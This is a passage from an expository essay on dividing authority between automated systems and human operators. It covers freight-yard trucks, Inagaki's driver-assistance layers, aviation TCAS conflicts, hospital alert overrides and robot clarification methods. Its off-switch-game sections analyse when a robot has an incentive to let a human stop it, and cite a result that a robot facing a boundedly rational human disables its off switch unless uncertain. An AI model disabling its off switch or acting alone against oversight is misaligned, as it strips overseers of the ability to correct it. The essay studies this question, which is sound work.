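Suppose the truck is on a rail crossing inside the yard, there is a 10% chance that a train arrives before anyone finishes checking, and a collision with the train would also cost 1,000,000. The threshold for stopping then rises from 0.005% to about 10%. The truck should drive on despite a 2% risk, without waiting for the operator, and a stop button that anybody can press becomes a hazard. The company can avoid most of this danger by choosing a better fallback state, such as "stopped, clear of the tracks".

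An airliner can't stop in mid-air while its crew thinks about a conflict, so "either may stop" doesn't help the crew.

### Should the person always decide?

Human-centred automation, a long-standing position, holds that people bear ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore be in command. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, finds the same idea in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. On this view, a system may warn the driver, but the driver decides how to respond.

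This keeps authority and blame in the same hands. It also protects against a system that has misread the situation, which every system sometimes does. But a warning works only if somebody responds to it in time. For a car whose driver hasn't noticed that the vehicle ahead is braking, Inagaki and Sheridan work out the probability of avoiding a crash:

- with a warning: D × N × R
- with automatic braking: D × N

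D is the probability that the computer recognizes the danger, N the probability that it registers that the driver isn't braking, and R the probability that she responds effectively to a warning. Since R can't be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these crashes as a warning does. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents 66% of them and automatic braking 94%.

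False alarms are equally likely whether the car warns the driver or brakes automatically. A needless warning is annoying, but needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. So the case for automatic braking depends on both how inattentive drivers are and how often the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one.

Inagaki himself argues that authority should shift with the situation. He describes three layers of assistance. The system first helps the driver perceive what is going on. If her behaviour doesn't fit the traffic, it alerts her. If the mismatch continues, or little time is left, it takes control. He acknowledges that the last step isn't fully compatible with the Convention or with the principles of human-centred automation.

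When a system takes control, it can leave the driver more or less power to resist. Under *hard protection*, she cannot override the system's action. If she steers towards a lane in which a faster car is approaching, for example, the system ignores her steering for a while. Under *soft protection*, the wheel stiffens, but she can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents the most collisions in Inagaki and Sheridan's model. It also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

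Inagaki and two colleagues tested how drivers in a simulator reacted to automated safety systems. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so computer error can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

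Soft protection looks like a sensible compromise, and Inagaki notes that drivers sometimes prefer it, but it works only if the driver gives up. The driver the system is meant to stop, one who is sure of herself and wrong, will push harder.

Regulators have also objected that drivers may stop paying attention if the car takes every emergency action for them. As of 2011, Japan treated automatic braking as a way to reduce collision damage rather than avoid collisions because of this concern. Inagaki doubts that the concern applies to emergency systems. He argues that drivers can relax when they rely on cruise control, but they gain nothing useful from the few seconds in which an emergency brake operates, and they risk their lives if they trust it wrongly. His argument is plausible, but he offers no data on how drivers behave once they own such a car.

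### The case for letting a human switch the machine off

Inagaki asks when a machine should take over from a person. Game theorists have studied the reverse problem of when a machine meant to help a person has reason to let her stop it. The standard model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In it, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot is uncertain about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

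Suppose the robot is 60% sure that U is +10 and otherwise expects it to be −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human permits the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The general result is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. The left side is what the robot can expect if it waits for a human who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best it can do alone. It can never lose by waiting, however confident it is, and it gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

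People make mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only if e is below 5%. When gains and losses are equal, the robot should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

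Their own treatment of error is more realistic, because the human is less likely to go wrong when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure (σ² is large) and her choices track what is good for her (π′ is large), and less reason when its estimate strongly favors one choice and she often overrules it.

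Two later papers reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too sure of itself won't defer to an unreliable human, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human communicate her preferences first, and proves that if she is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more of it made their simulated robot less valuable, especially when the robot had many actions to choose from.

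### What changes when the machine has private information

In the off-switch game, the human has all the information the robot has. The truck's operator and the robot's operator in Tong's warehouse lack some of the information their machines have. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side its own observations and find that the argument that the robot should always defer to the human no longer holds, even when the human is perfectly rational.

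Their main example is about deleting files. A human's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0. If somebody does, it is worth the following:

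| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing from being asked. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Always asking does worse than it could because it discards what the assistant knows about the code. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human still refuses on version 1.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

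This result depends on the −1 being small, so it doesn't by itself justify a truck that drives on without asking. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 destroyed something valuable and scored −100. The best policy would then be for the assistant to abandon legacy code without asking, but to ask before running modern code. Either party could stop the action, and it would go ahead only if both allowed it, which is the arrangement that the yard's numbers supported. Private information is a reason to let a machine act alone if its mistakes would do little harm, but only to let it stop alone if they would be very harmful.

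Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely decide alone, even if neither knows the whole situation. The same is true if the other party can pass on everything it has observed. In the example above, full communication would let the pair run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2. A good challenge procedure is meant to get some of that improvement by giving the relevant fact to whoever is deciding.

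However, giving the human more information doesn't always make deferring to her more attractive. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant's best policy is always to ask if the human can see only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. If she can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. When it does ask, she can then infer that the code is of the other type, and knowing her exact version lets her make full use of that. The average rises from 1 to 1.33, even though she decides less often. So if a company gives its operators better displays, it doesn't follow that it should also give them more authority.

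In these one-round games, both sides want the same thing and asking has no drawback, whereas in a control room asking takes time and attention. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often cases like their examples arise. The games are useful for exposing a false assumption, such as the idea that the human should always decide because she is rational, but they are not a sound basis for deciding how much authority a real machine should have.

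### Aircraft that receive two instructions

Aviation has had to settle this question in practice. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. If one comes close, TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, a warning to look out for it. If a collision seems likely, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so a crew can receive contradictory instructions from the two.

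On January 31, 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo while another of the airline's aircraft, flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising nearby at 37,000 feet. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an alert appeared on the controllers' screens 57 seconds before the aircraft came closest. Twelve seconds later, a trainee controller told the 747 to descend, an instruction he had meant for the DC-10. The 747's crew replied that they had the other aircraft in sight, and while they were reading the instruction back, their TCAS issued a command to climb.

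The captain descended, and so did the DC-10, because its crew was following TCAS. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that the controllers then gave an instruction to flight 957, which did not exist. The 747's crew swerved at the last moment, and the aircraft passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre caused serious injuries to nine people on the 747 and minor injuries to 91, but nobody died.

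The Commission adopted its report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after 71 people died in a midair collision in which one crew had manoeuvred against a resolution advisory. The Commission asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to state explicitly that pilots should comply with these advisories and that manoeuvring against one is dangerous.

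On the night of July 1, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS then instructed them to climb, but they kept descending. On the cockpit recording, one crew member points out the "climb" instruction, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down.

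*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, gives a timeline for the Boeing. Its TCAS issued "descend, descend" at 21:34:56. The crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. At 21:35:10 TCAS issued an instruction to descend faster. The crew reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich at 21:35:19, and the two aircraft collided 13 seconds later at 34,890 feet. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that the Tupolev's crew never told the controller about their own advisory.

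| | Japan Airlines, 2001 | Überlingen, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller had | Radar positions and a conflict alert, but no information about the advisories. The trainee had confused the two aircraft. | Radar positions, but no information about the advisories until the Boeing's report, 13 seconds before impact |
| What the crew that descended against TCAS had | A view of the other aircraft, an instruction to descend and an advisory to climb, but no direct information about the other crew's advisory | An instruction to descend and an advisory to climb, but no direct information about the other crew's advisory |
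| What TCAS had | The range and altitude of the other aircraft and coordinated advisories, but no data on the controller's instruction | The same |

Neither captain was reckless. Controllers separate aircraft all day and usually have a wider view of the traffic than any crew, so a pilot could reasonably assume that the controller had taken everything into account. But the controller didn't know about the advisories, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction. Only the crews had received both, and they had seconds to choose between them.

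The investigators put much of the blame on the rules. Aviation Safety Network lists two main causes in its summary of the Japanese findings, the controllers' mix-up and the pilots' decision to follow the controllers instead of TCAS. BFU found that the published rules on TCAS from ICAO, manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also found that the Swiss air traffic control company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

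Unlike with one truck and one operator, each crew's safe choice in these cases depends on what the other crew does. If both crews at Überlingen had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, which would also have moved them apart. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A rule about which source takes precedence is valuable even if that source is sometimes the less well-informed one, because it lets each crew predict what the other will do.

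There are also good reasons to pick TCAS. It updates its data continually and coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, whereas a controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and explain it by radio to each crew in turn.

### The rule, its exceptions and how well pilots follow it

Since ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, a pilot who receives a resolution advisory must follow it immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The pilot tells the controller as soon as workload permits. The controller must not then try to change the aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic until the crew reports that the conflict is over and they are returning to their clearance.

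Pilots are expected to comply with a resolution advisory even if they can see the other aircraft. This rightly excludes the sort of private information that flight 907's crew had, since a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height from a distance. A traffic advisory alone doesn't entitle a crew to manoeuvre.

The main exception is that a pilot need not follow an advisory if it would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, told FlightGlobal that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding a collision with terrain. The pilot can therefore overrule an advisory because of a few such dangers, but not because they would choose a different direction to avoid the other aircraft.

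The rule has not removed the conflict entirely. Controllers usually learn about an advisory only when a pilot reports it, and until then they may keep giving instructions. In 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, an Airbus and a business jet were both following their advisories when a controller told the jet, which was climbing, to descend. Its crew obeyed, even though ICAO had changed the rule eight years earlier, and TCAS had to reverse both advisories. Some countries now send advisories to the controller's screen automatically, though ICAO has no provisions for how controllers should use them.

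Pilots comply imperfectly even without a contradictory instruction. In its 2017 guide to collision avoidance systems, EUROCONTROL found that pilots followed resolution advisories inaccurately in about 25% of cases. An inaccurate response can be a move in the right direction that is too slow or too sharp, so the figure doesn't measure disobedience. Lack of practice probably contributes. Resolution advisories occur about once in 1,000 flight hours on short- and medium-haul aircraft and once in 3,000 on long-haul aircraft, so a long-haul pilot who flies 750 hours a year can expect one roughly every four years.

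Airbus now offers an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself, much as some fighter jets pull up automatically before they hit the ground. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reacted within about two seconds, but the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. An autopilot removes the pilot's reaction time and much of the inaccuracy of manual flying, though it can't make an airliner respond instantly. In Inagaki's terms, this is soft protection, because the pilot can disconnect it. With such an autopilot engaged, the crews of flight 907 and the Tupolev would have had to switch it off to follow the controller's instruction to descend.

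## Choosing when to challenge an instruction

A crew that receives a resolution advisory has seconds to act, so ICAO's rule requires them to respond without asking questions first. A stationary truck usually has time to query an order. If it never does, it will carry out all the operator's mistakes, but she will spend her shift answering trucks if they query every order, so the company has to choose a setting in between.

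### When a challenge pays

Let p be the probability that an instruction is wrong, r the probability that a challenge leads the operator to correct it, L the loss if the truck carries it out anyway, and c the cost of asking. A challenge pays when

p × r × L > c

Suppose an operator orders a truck to back into a loading bay. One in 200 such orders is wrong, a wrong order causes 10,000 in damage, and asking her to confirm costs 10 in delay and attention. If she corrects 80% of her wrong orders when the truck asks, a challenge is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 40, or four times its cost. If she usually confirms without looking and corrects only 10%, a challenge is worth 5, or half its cost, and the truck may as well not ask.

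The right value of p depends on what the truck's sensors show at that moment, so it can be far above the yard's average when the scanner registers something in the bay. The downside of a challenge, c, includes more than a few seconds of waiting. The operator may withdraw a correct instruction because the challenge made her doubt it, and interrupting her does more harm when several trucks need her attention at once.

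If the operator is attentive, this arithmetic favours challenging every order to back into a bay. But nobody stays attentive through thousands of questions whose answer is "yes", so r falls as challenges become more frequent. The formula works for a single challenge, so a company setting a policy also has to allow for the effect of each challenge on the next.

*PACT* (2026), a method for robots that help people with a series of tasks, includes a simple score that charges for every question:

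U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80. If it asks once every five steps, it has to be right 96% of the time to get the same score, and if it asks at every step, it cannot score more than 0.5. The score is useful for comparing robots that do similar low-risk work, but it leaves out L, so a dropped spoon counts as much as a crushed foot. A yard should not use it to decide whether a truck asks about the steam.

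### Why most challenges are false

Wrong instructions are rare in a well-run yard, so most of the instructions flagged by even a good detector will be correct. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 instructions are wrong, and the company can choose between two settings for the trucks' detector. All the rates here are assumptions.

| Setting | True challenges (50 wrong instructions) | False challenges (9,950 correct instructions) | Share of challenges that are justified |
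|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: flags 90% of wrong instructions and 5% of correct ones | 45 | about 498 | 8% |
| Stricter: flags 70% of wrong instructions and 0.5% of correct ones | 35 | about 50 | 41% |

The looser setting flags ten more wrong instructions but makes about 448 more false challenges. If operators consider every challenge properly, it is the better choice whenever a missed challenge does more harm than about 45 false ones. In the loading bay, a missed challenge does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one, so the looser setting is clearly better.

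Now suppose that operators get into the habit of confirming challenged instructions. Under the looser setting, they confirm the instruction despite half of the true challenges, and under the stricter one they do so despite a tenth. The looser setting then stops 22.5 errors and the stricter one stops 31.5. The stricter setting is better however errors are weighed against questions, because it stops more errors and leads to fewer questions. For the looser setting to stop as many errors, operators would have to act on at least 70% of its true challenges.

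Engineers usually choose something like the looser setting. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Designers try to miss as few critical events as possible, so they set alarm thresholds very low, and most of the alarms turn out to be false.

Computer security has had the same problem for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that when intrusions are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who measured between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a real security operations centre. Only 0.01% of them came from true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. Those alerts resemble the truck's report of an obstacle when it stops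 for steam.

Security staff can write an exclusion to stop a rule from producing alerts about a known harmless activity, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how exclusions accumulate and persist. If a yard's trucks were set to ignore white clouds beside the valve, the operator would face many fewer questions. But the trucks would also fail to challenge an instruction when a trailer wrapped in white sheeting was parked in the same spot.

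A manager can also choose a setting by first deciding how many false challenges people can tolerate. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) takes this approach with a driving aid that uses sound to detect hidden hazards. The designer sets a maximum false-alarm rate, and the method detects as many real hazards as it can within that limit. A rate that looks small can still be intolerable because the system makes so many checks. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. (The first figure represents only six actual alarms, because the researchers had about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.) Even the strictest limit would give a driver a false alarm about once a minute. If the yard's operators issue 10,000 instructions a week, the looser setting means about 78 challenges a day and the stricter one about 12. Those numbers are easier for a manager to judge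 than percentages.

### How often people dismiss challenges

The best measurements come from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug the patient may be allergic to, the software pauses the order until the doctor withdraws it or gives a reason for continuing, so the alert is a challenge in the sense used here. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 such alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

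Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before, and in 52% the patient had taken it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital may be able to suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, so it does not prove fatigue or unsafe care.

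Still, if doctors were weighing each alert, they would presumably override far fewer of the dangerous ones. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often know when a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. An operator who does this will also dismiss the rare alert that matters.

Prescribers override some other alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. These prescribers seem to have been using what they knew about the patient instead of dismissing alerts by reflex. The two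 studies differ in drugs and patients, so better targeting can't explain all of the gap between 99% and 37%.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an older review which found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Making alerts harder to dismiss is risky. The same paper mentions an alert that almost completely blocked orders and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

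None of these figures shows that a large number of alerts causes people to ignore them. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* comes closer. It reports an experiment in which 30 people provided patient care, half with default alarm thresholds on their monitors and half with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The group with adjusted thresholds got fewer alarms and responded to more of them. This supports using the stricter setting, though the experiment was small.

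*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, has evidence on what happens over a long session. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and it can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The user is checking the machine's proposal instead of rechecking her own instruction, but she can fall into the same habit. Users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the tool presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

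Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If r were 0.136 in the loading-bay example, a challenge would be worth 6.8 and would no longer cover its cost of 10.

There are reasons to think these rates are lower than an operator's would be. Anthropic published them to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some of the drop after 50 requests may come from differences between people, since those who click fastest get through the most requests. The announcement doesn't say how often the automated check blocks safe commands, which a comparison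 like the one in the table also needs.

The evidence from driving is more mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that studies have repeatedly found that false alarms make people less likely to respond (the cry-wolf effect). But in some simulator studies, drivers braked faster with warnings than without them, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false. Frequent false alarms may make a beep less effective, but to a smaller degree than a question, because the driver doesn't have to answer a beep.

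Song and Wolfe also tested when to give a warning. They showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to indicate which side a hazard was on. Drivers located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when a tone sounded half a second beforehand, compared with 289 milliseconds when the tone and the hazard started together. The early tone reduced accuracy by only about 3%. But every video contained a hazard, so the experiment did not test for false alarms, the main disadvantage of early warnings. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, the earlier an alert comes, the more likely it is that the threat will disappear and leave a false alarm. If a truck sends a query about a cloud from 100 metres away, the operator has more time to check, but some clouds will clear before the truck arrives.

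### What a challenge means to the person who receives it

An operator may also reasonably ignore a challenge because challenges have not been a sign of danger. The operator in Tong's warehouse, for example, allows the robot's high-speed grab because she puts the chance of a failing shelf at 30%. With payoffs of +430 for a sound shelf and −840 for a failing one, she would stop the grab only if she put that chance above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

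The robot's sensors show that the shelf is failing, and it can ask her to review the grab, but the team loses 100 if it asks. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she approves the grab. The team loses the 100 and the stack still falls. A robot that can predict her answer therefore does better not to ask, even though it has the information she needs.

Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a failing shelf. The request raises her estimate from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab. Tong also assumes that the robot is unsure about her priorities, with a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grab and a 50% chance that she would accept the breakages for speed. When the shelf is failing, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of shelves are failing, the average gain over all grabs is 0.3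 × 320 = 96.

In the formula for a single challenge, p is 1 because the robot is certain, r is 0.5, L is 840 and c is 100. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she wants to stop hazardous grabs is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare failing shelves are, because the robot asks only when it has found one. When she ignores requests, r is zero and asking is never worthwhile.

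If the robot also asked about sound shelves, a request would carry no information and she would be back at 30%. The yard's detector lies between these cases. Under its looser setting, 8% of challenges are justified, and under the stricter one 41% are. With Tong's payoffs and no other information, even an alert and careful operator would let the truck continue after every challenge under the looser setting, since 8% is below the 34% threshold, and stop it at every challenge under the stricter one. Knowing the detector's record would help her, and *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition for finding mines, suggests that future research test the benefit of showing operators what share of alarms are correct.

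The game is much simpler than a real warehouse. The shelf is either sound or failing, and the robot always detects which. The operator can stop the grab but can't order a slower one, and checking adds no penalty for her beyond the robot's penalty for asking. She and the robot want the same outcome, and her priorities are unrelated to the state of the shelf. Tong does not test any of this on real operators.

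The exact results also cover only one round. Over several rounds, an operator who ignores requests may learn from the toppled stacks, but this is a wasteful way to learn. The robot can instead keep asking while she ignores it, so she takes its requests seriously from the next round on. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but has not worked out the best policy over time.

### Setting the threshold from examples

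The yard's detector rates were assumptions, so a company needs to set a real threshold from its own data. One simple rule is for the system to ask for clarification when its model is almost equally confident in its two best options. *AmbiK* (2025), which presents a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing robots, reviews this rule as one of several methods. But someone still has to decide how close the two confidence levels must be, and the rule doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

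Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, solve this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to decide which answers a model cannot yet rule out. Their system, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a large language model. It works as follows:

1. Collect calibration examples, each with an instruction, a description of the scene and the correct action. Ren and colleagues used 400.
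2. For each example, have the model list four possible actions, add "an option not listed here", and record the model's confidence in each. The example's score is 1 minus the confidence in the correct action, so a high score means that the model nearly missed it.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. The cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of examples. With 400 examples and an ε of 15%, it is the 341st score.
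4. In a new situation, keep every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. These actions are the *prediction set*. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.2. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.04, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

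The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85%. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.)

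This works even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because a poor model produces larger sets and therefore more questions. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help 67% of the time when using PaLM-2L, its main language model. With GPT-3.5, it had to ask 86% of the time to choose the right plan equally often.

In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked questions. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had hidden some of the preferences from the robot, so an ordinary job would probably need fewer questions. KnowNo still sets only the error rate, and the number of questions varies. *Evidence of Absence* instead sets the false alarm rate and lets the number of misses vary. A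 company can't set limits on both errors and unnecessary questions unless it improves the detector.

The guarantee fails if new situations differ from the examples. For example, steam may linger much longer in January than it did in July, when a yard calibrated its trucks. The guarantee is also an average, so the success rate could be 85% overall but much lower beside the valve.

KnowNo also assumes that the robot has a correct description of the scene and can carry out whatever action it chooses. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, below the target of 85%.

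The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If she answered wrongly 10% of the time and the robot asked in 67% of tasks, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, would have lowered the rate much further.

### Newer methods, and instructions that are clear but wrong

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. Their robot generates several possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text then picks the results that fit the instruction, or chooses "none of the above". If several movements remain in the prediction set, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movements, which also gives it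 new training data. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model. Separating unclear instructions from actions the machine can't perform is useful in a yard too, since an answer about the steam won't help a truck with jammed steering.

A robot can also try to resolve an ambiguity itself before asking. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested this on 60 ambiguous requests. The system worked out the missing information in 35, failed in 9, and flagged the other 16 as uncertain. It would therefore need to question the surgeon about only 27% of requests, but a 15% failure rate is hard to accept in an operating theatre. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) looks for questions that narrow down the possibilities quickly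 and are easy to answer.

All these methods detect instructions that are unclear or that the robot can't carry out. An order to drive into the steam is clear but may still be wrong. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not account for human error.

The yard could use the log of stops that a worker later checked to calibrate its trucks on the action that turned out to be right, instead of the one the operator meant. But if only 0.5% of instructions are wrong, a truck that always obeys is right 99.5% of the time, so it meets an 85% target without challenging anything. The company would have to set ε below 0.5% to make the trucks challenge any instructions. With an ε of 0.1%, conformal prediction needs at least 999 examples before it can rule out any action, and only about five of those would be wrong instructions.

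*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) suggests a way around this. Its method compares each new instruction separately with past ambiguous instructions and past clear ones, and can ask for clarification if the instruction looks ambiguous or the comparison is inconclusive. A yard could do the same with wrong and correct instructions, and choose a threshold that catches, say, 90% of the wrong ones, however rare they are. It would first have to collect wrong instructions, and at the assumed rate it would have to check 10,000 instructions to find 50.

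## Wording the challenge and the answer

When a truck's detector flags an instruction, the wording of the message on the operator's screen affects whether she corrects a mistake or just confirms it. The shortest version is "Obstacle ahead. Proceed?", with yes and no buttons. But she has already ordered the truck to proceed, so "yes" only repeats her instruction. The truck gets no new information about the obstacle, and the log doesn't show whether she checked her camera feed before answering.

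The message could instead ask her for an observation: "What is the white cloud, and can you see the ground behind it?" This question is harder to answer by reflex, and the answer contains facts the truck can use.

### Permission or observation

The earlier estimate that her "go" leaves a 0.1% risk of somebody being in the steam assumed that she looks at every cloud and misses one person in 20. Suppose she approves half of the requests without looking. Of the 2,000 occupied clouds in every 100,000, she would send the truck into 1,050 instead of 100, and the risk after a "go" would be about 1.1%. The log would record each "go" the same way in both cases.

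Asking for an observation also reveals when nobody has the necessary information. If steam hides the ground, an honest operator has to answer "no" to the second half of the question, which shows that somebody must go and look or wait for the steam to clear. If the question is only "Proceed?", she has to turn "I can't tell" into a yes or a no, and with trucks queueing she will often choose yes.

An observation takes longer to give than a permission, and software may misread an answer in free text. A short menu of choices such as "steam", "solid object" and "can't tell" prevents most misreadings. Observations can also be wrong, like the advice that led a Waymo car past a stopped school bus in Austin. But someone can later check an observation against the camera recording, which they can't do with a bare "yes".

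### The parts of a challenge

A usable challenge has six parts. The table gives wording for each part in two freight yard cases. In the first, the truck challenges the operator's order to drive on. In the second, the operator challenges the truck's instruction to send a worker to clear an obstacle.

| Part | Truck to operator | Operator to truck |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction as understood | "Order received: Truck 7 to continue along Lane 3 to Bay 12." | "Request received: send a worker to clear an obstacle from Lane 3." |
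| The conflicting evidence | "The laser scanner registers a solid object 8 metres ahead." | "A steam valve vents there at shift change, and the camera shows a white cloud." |
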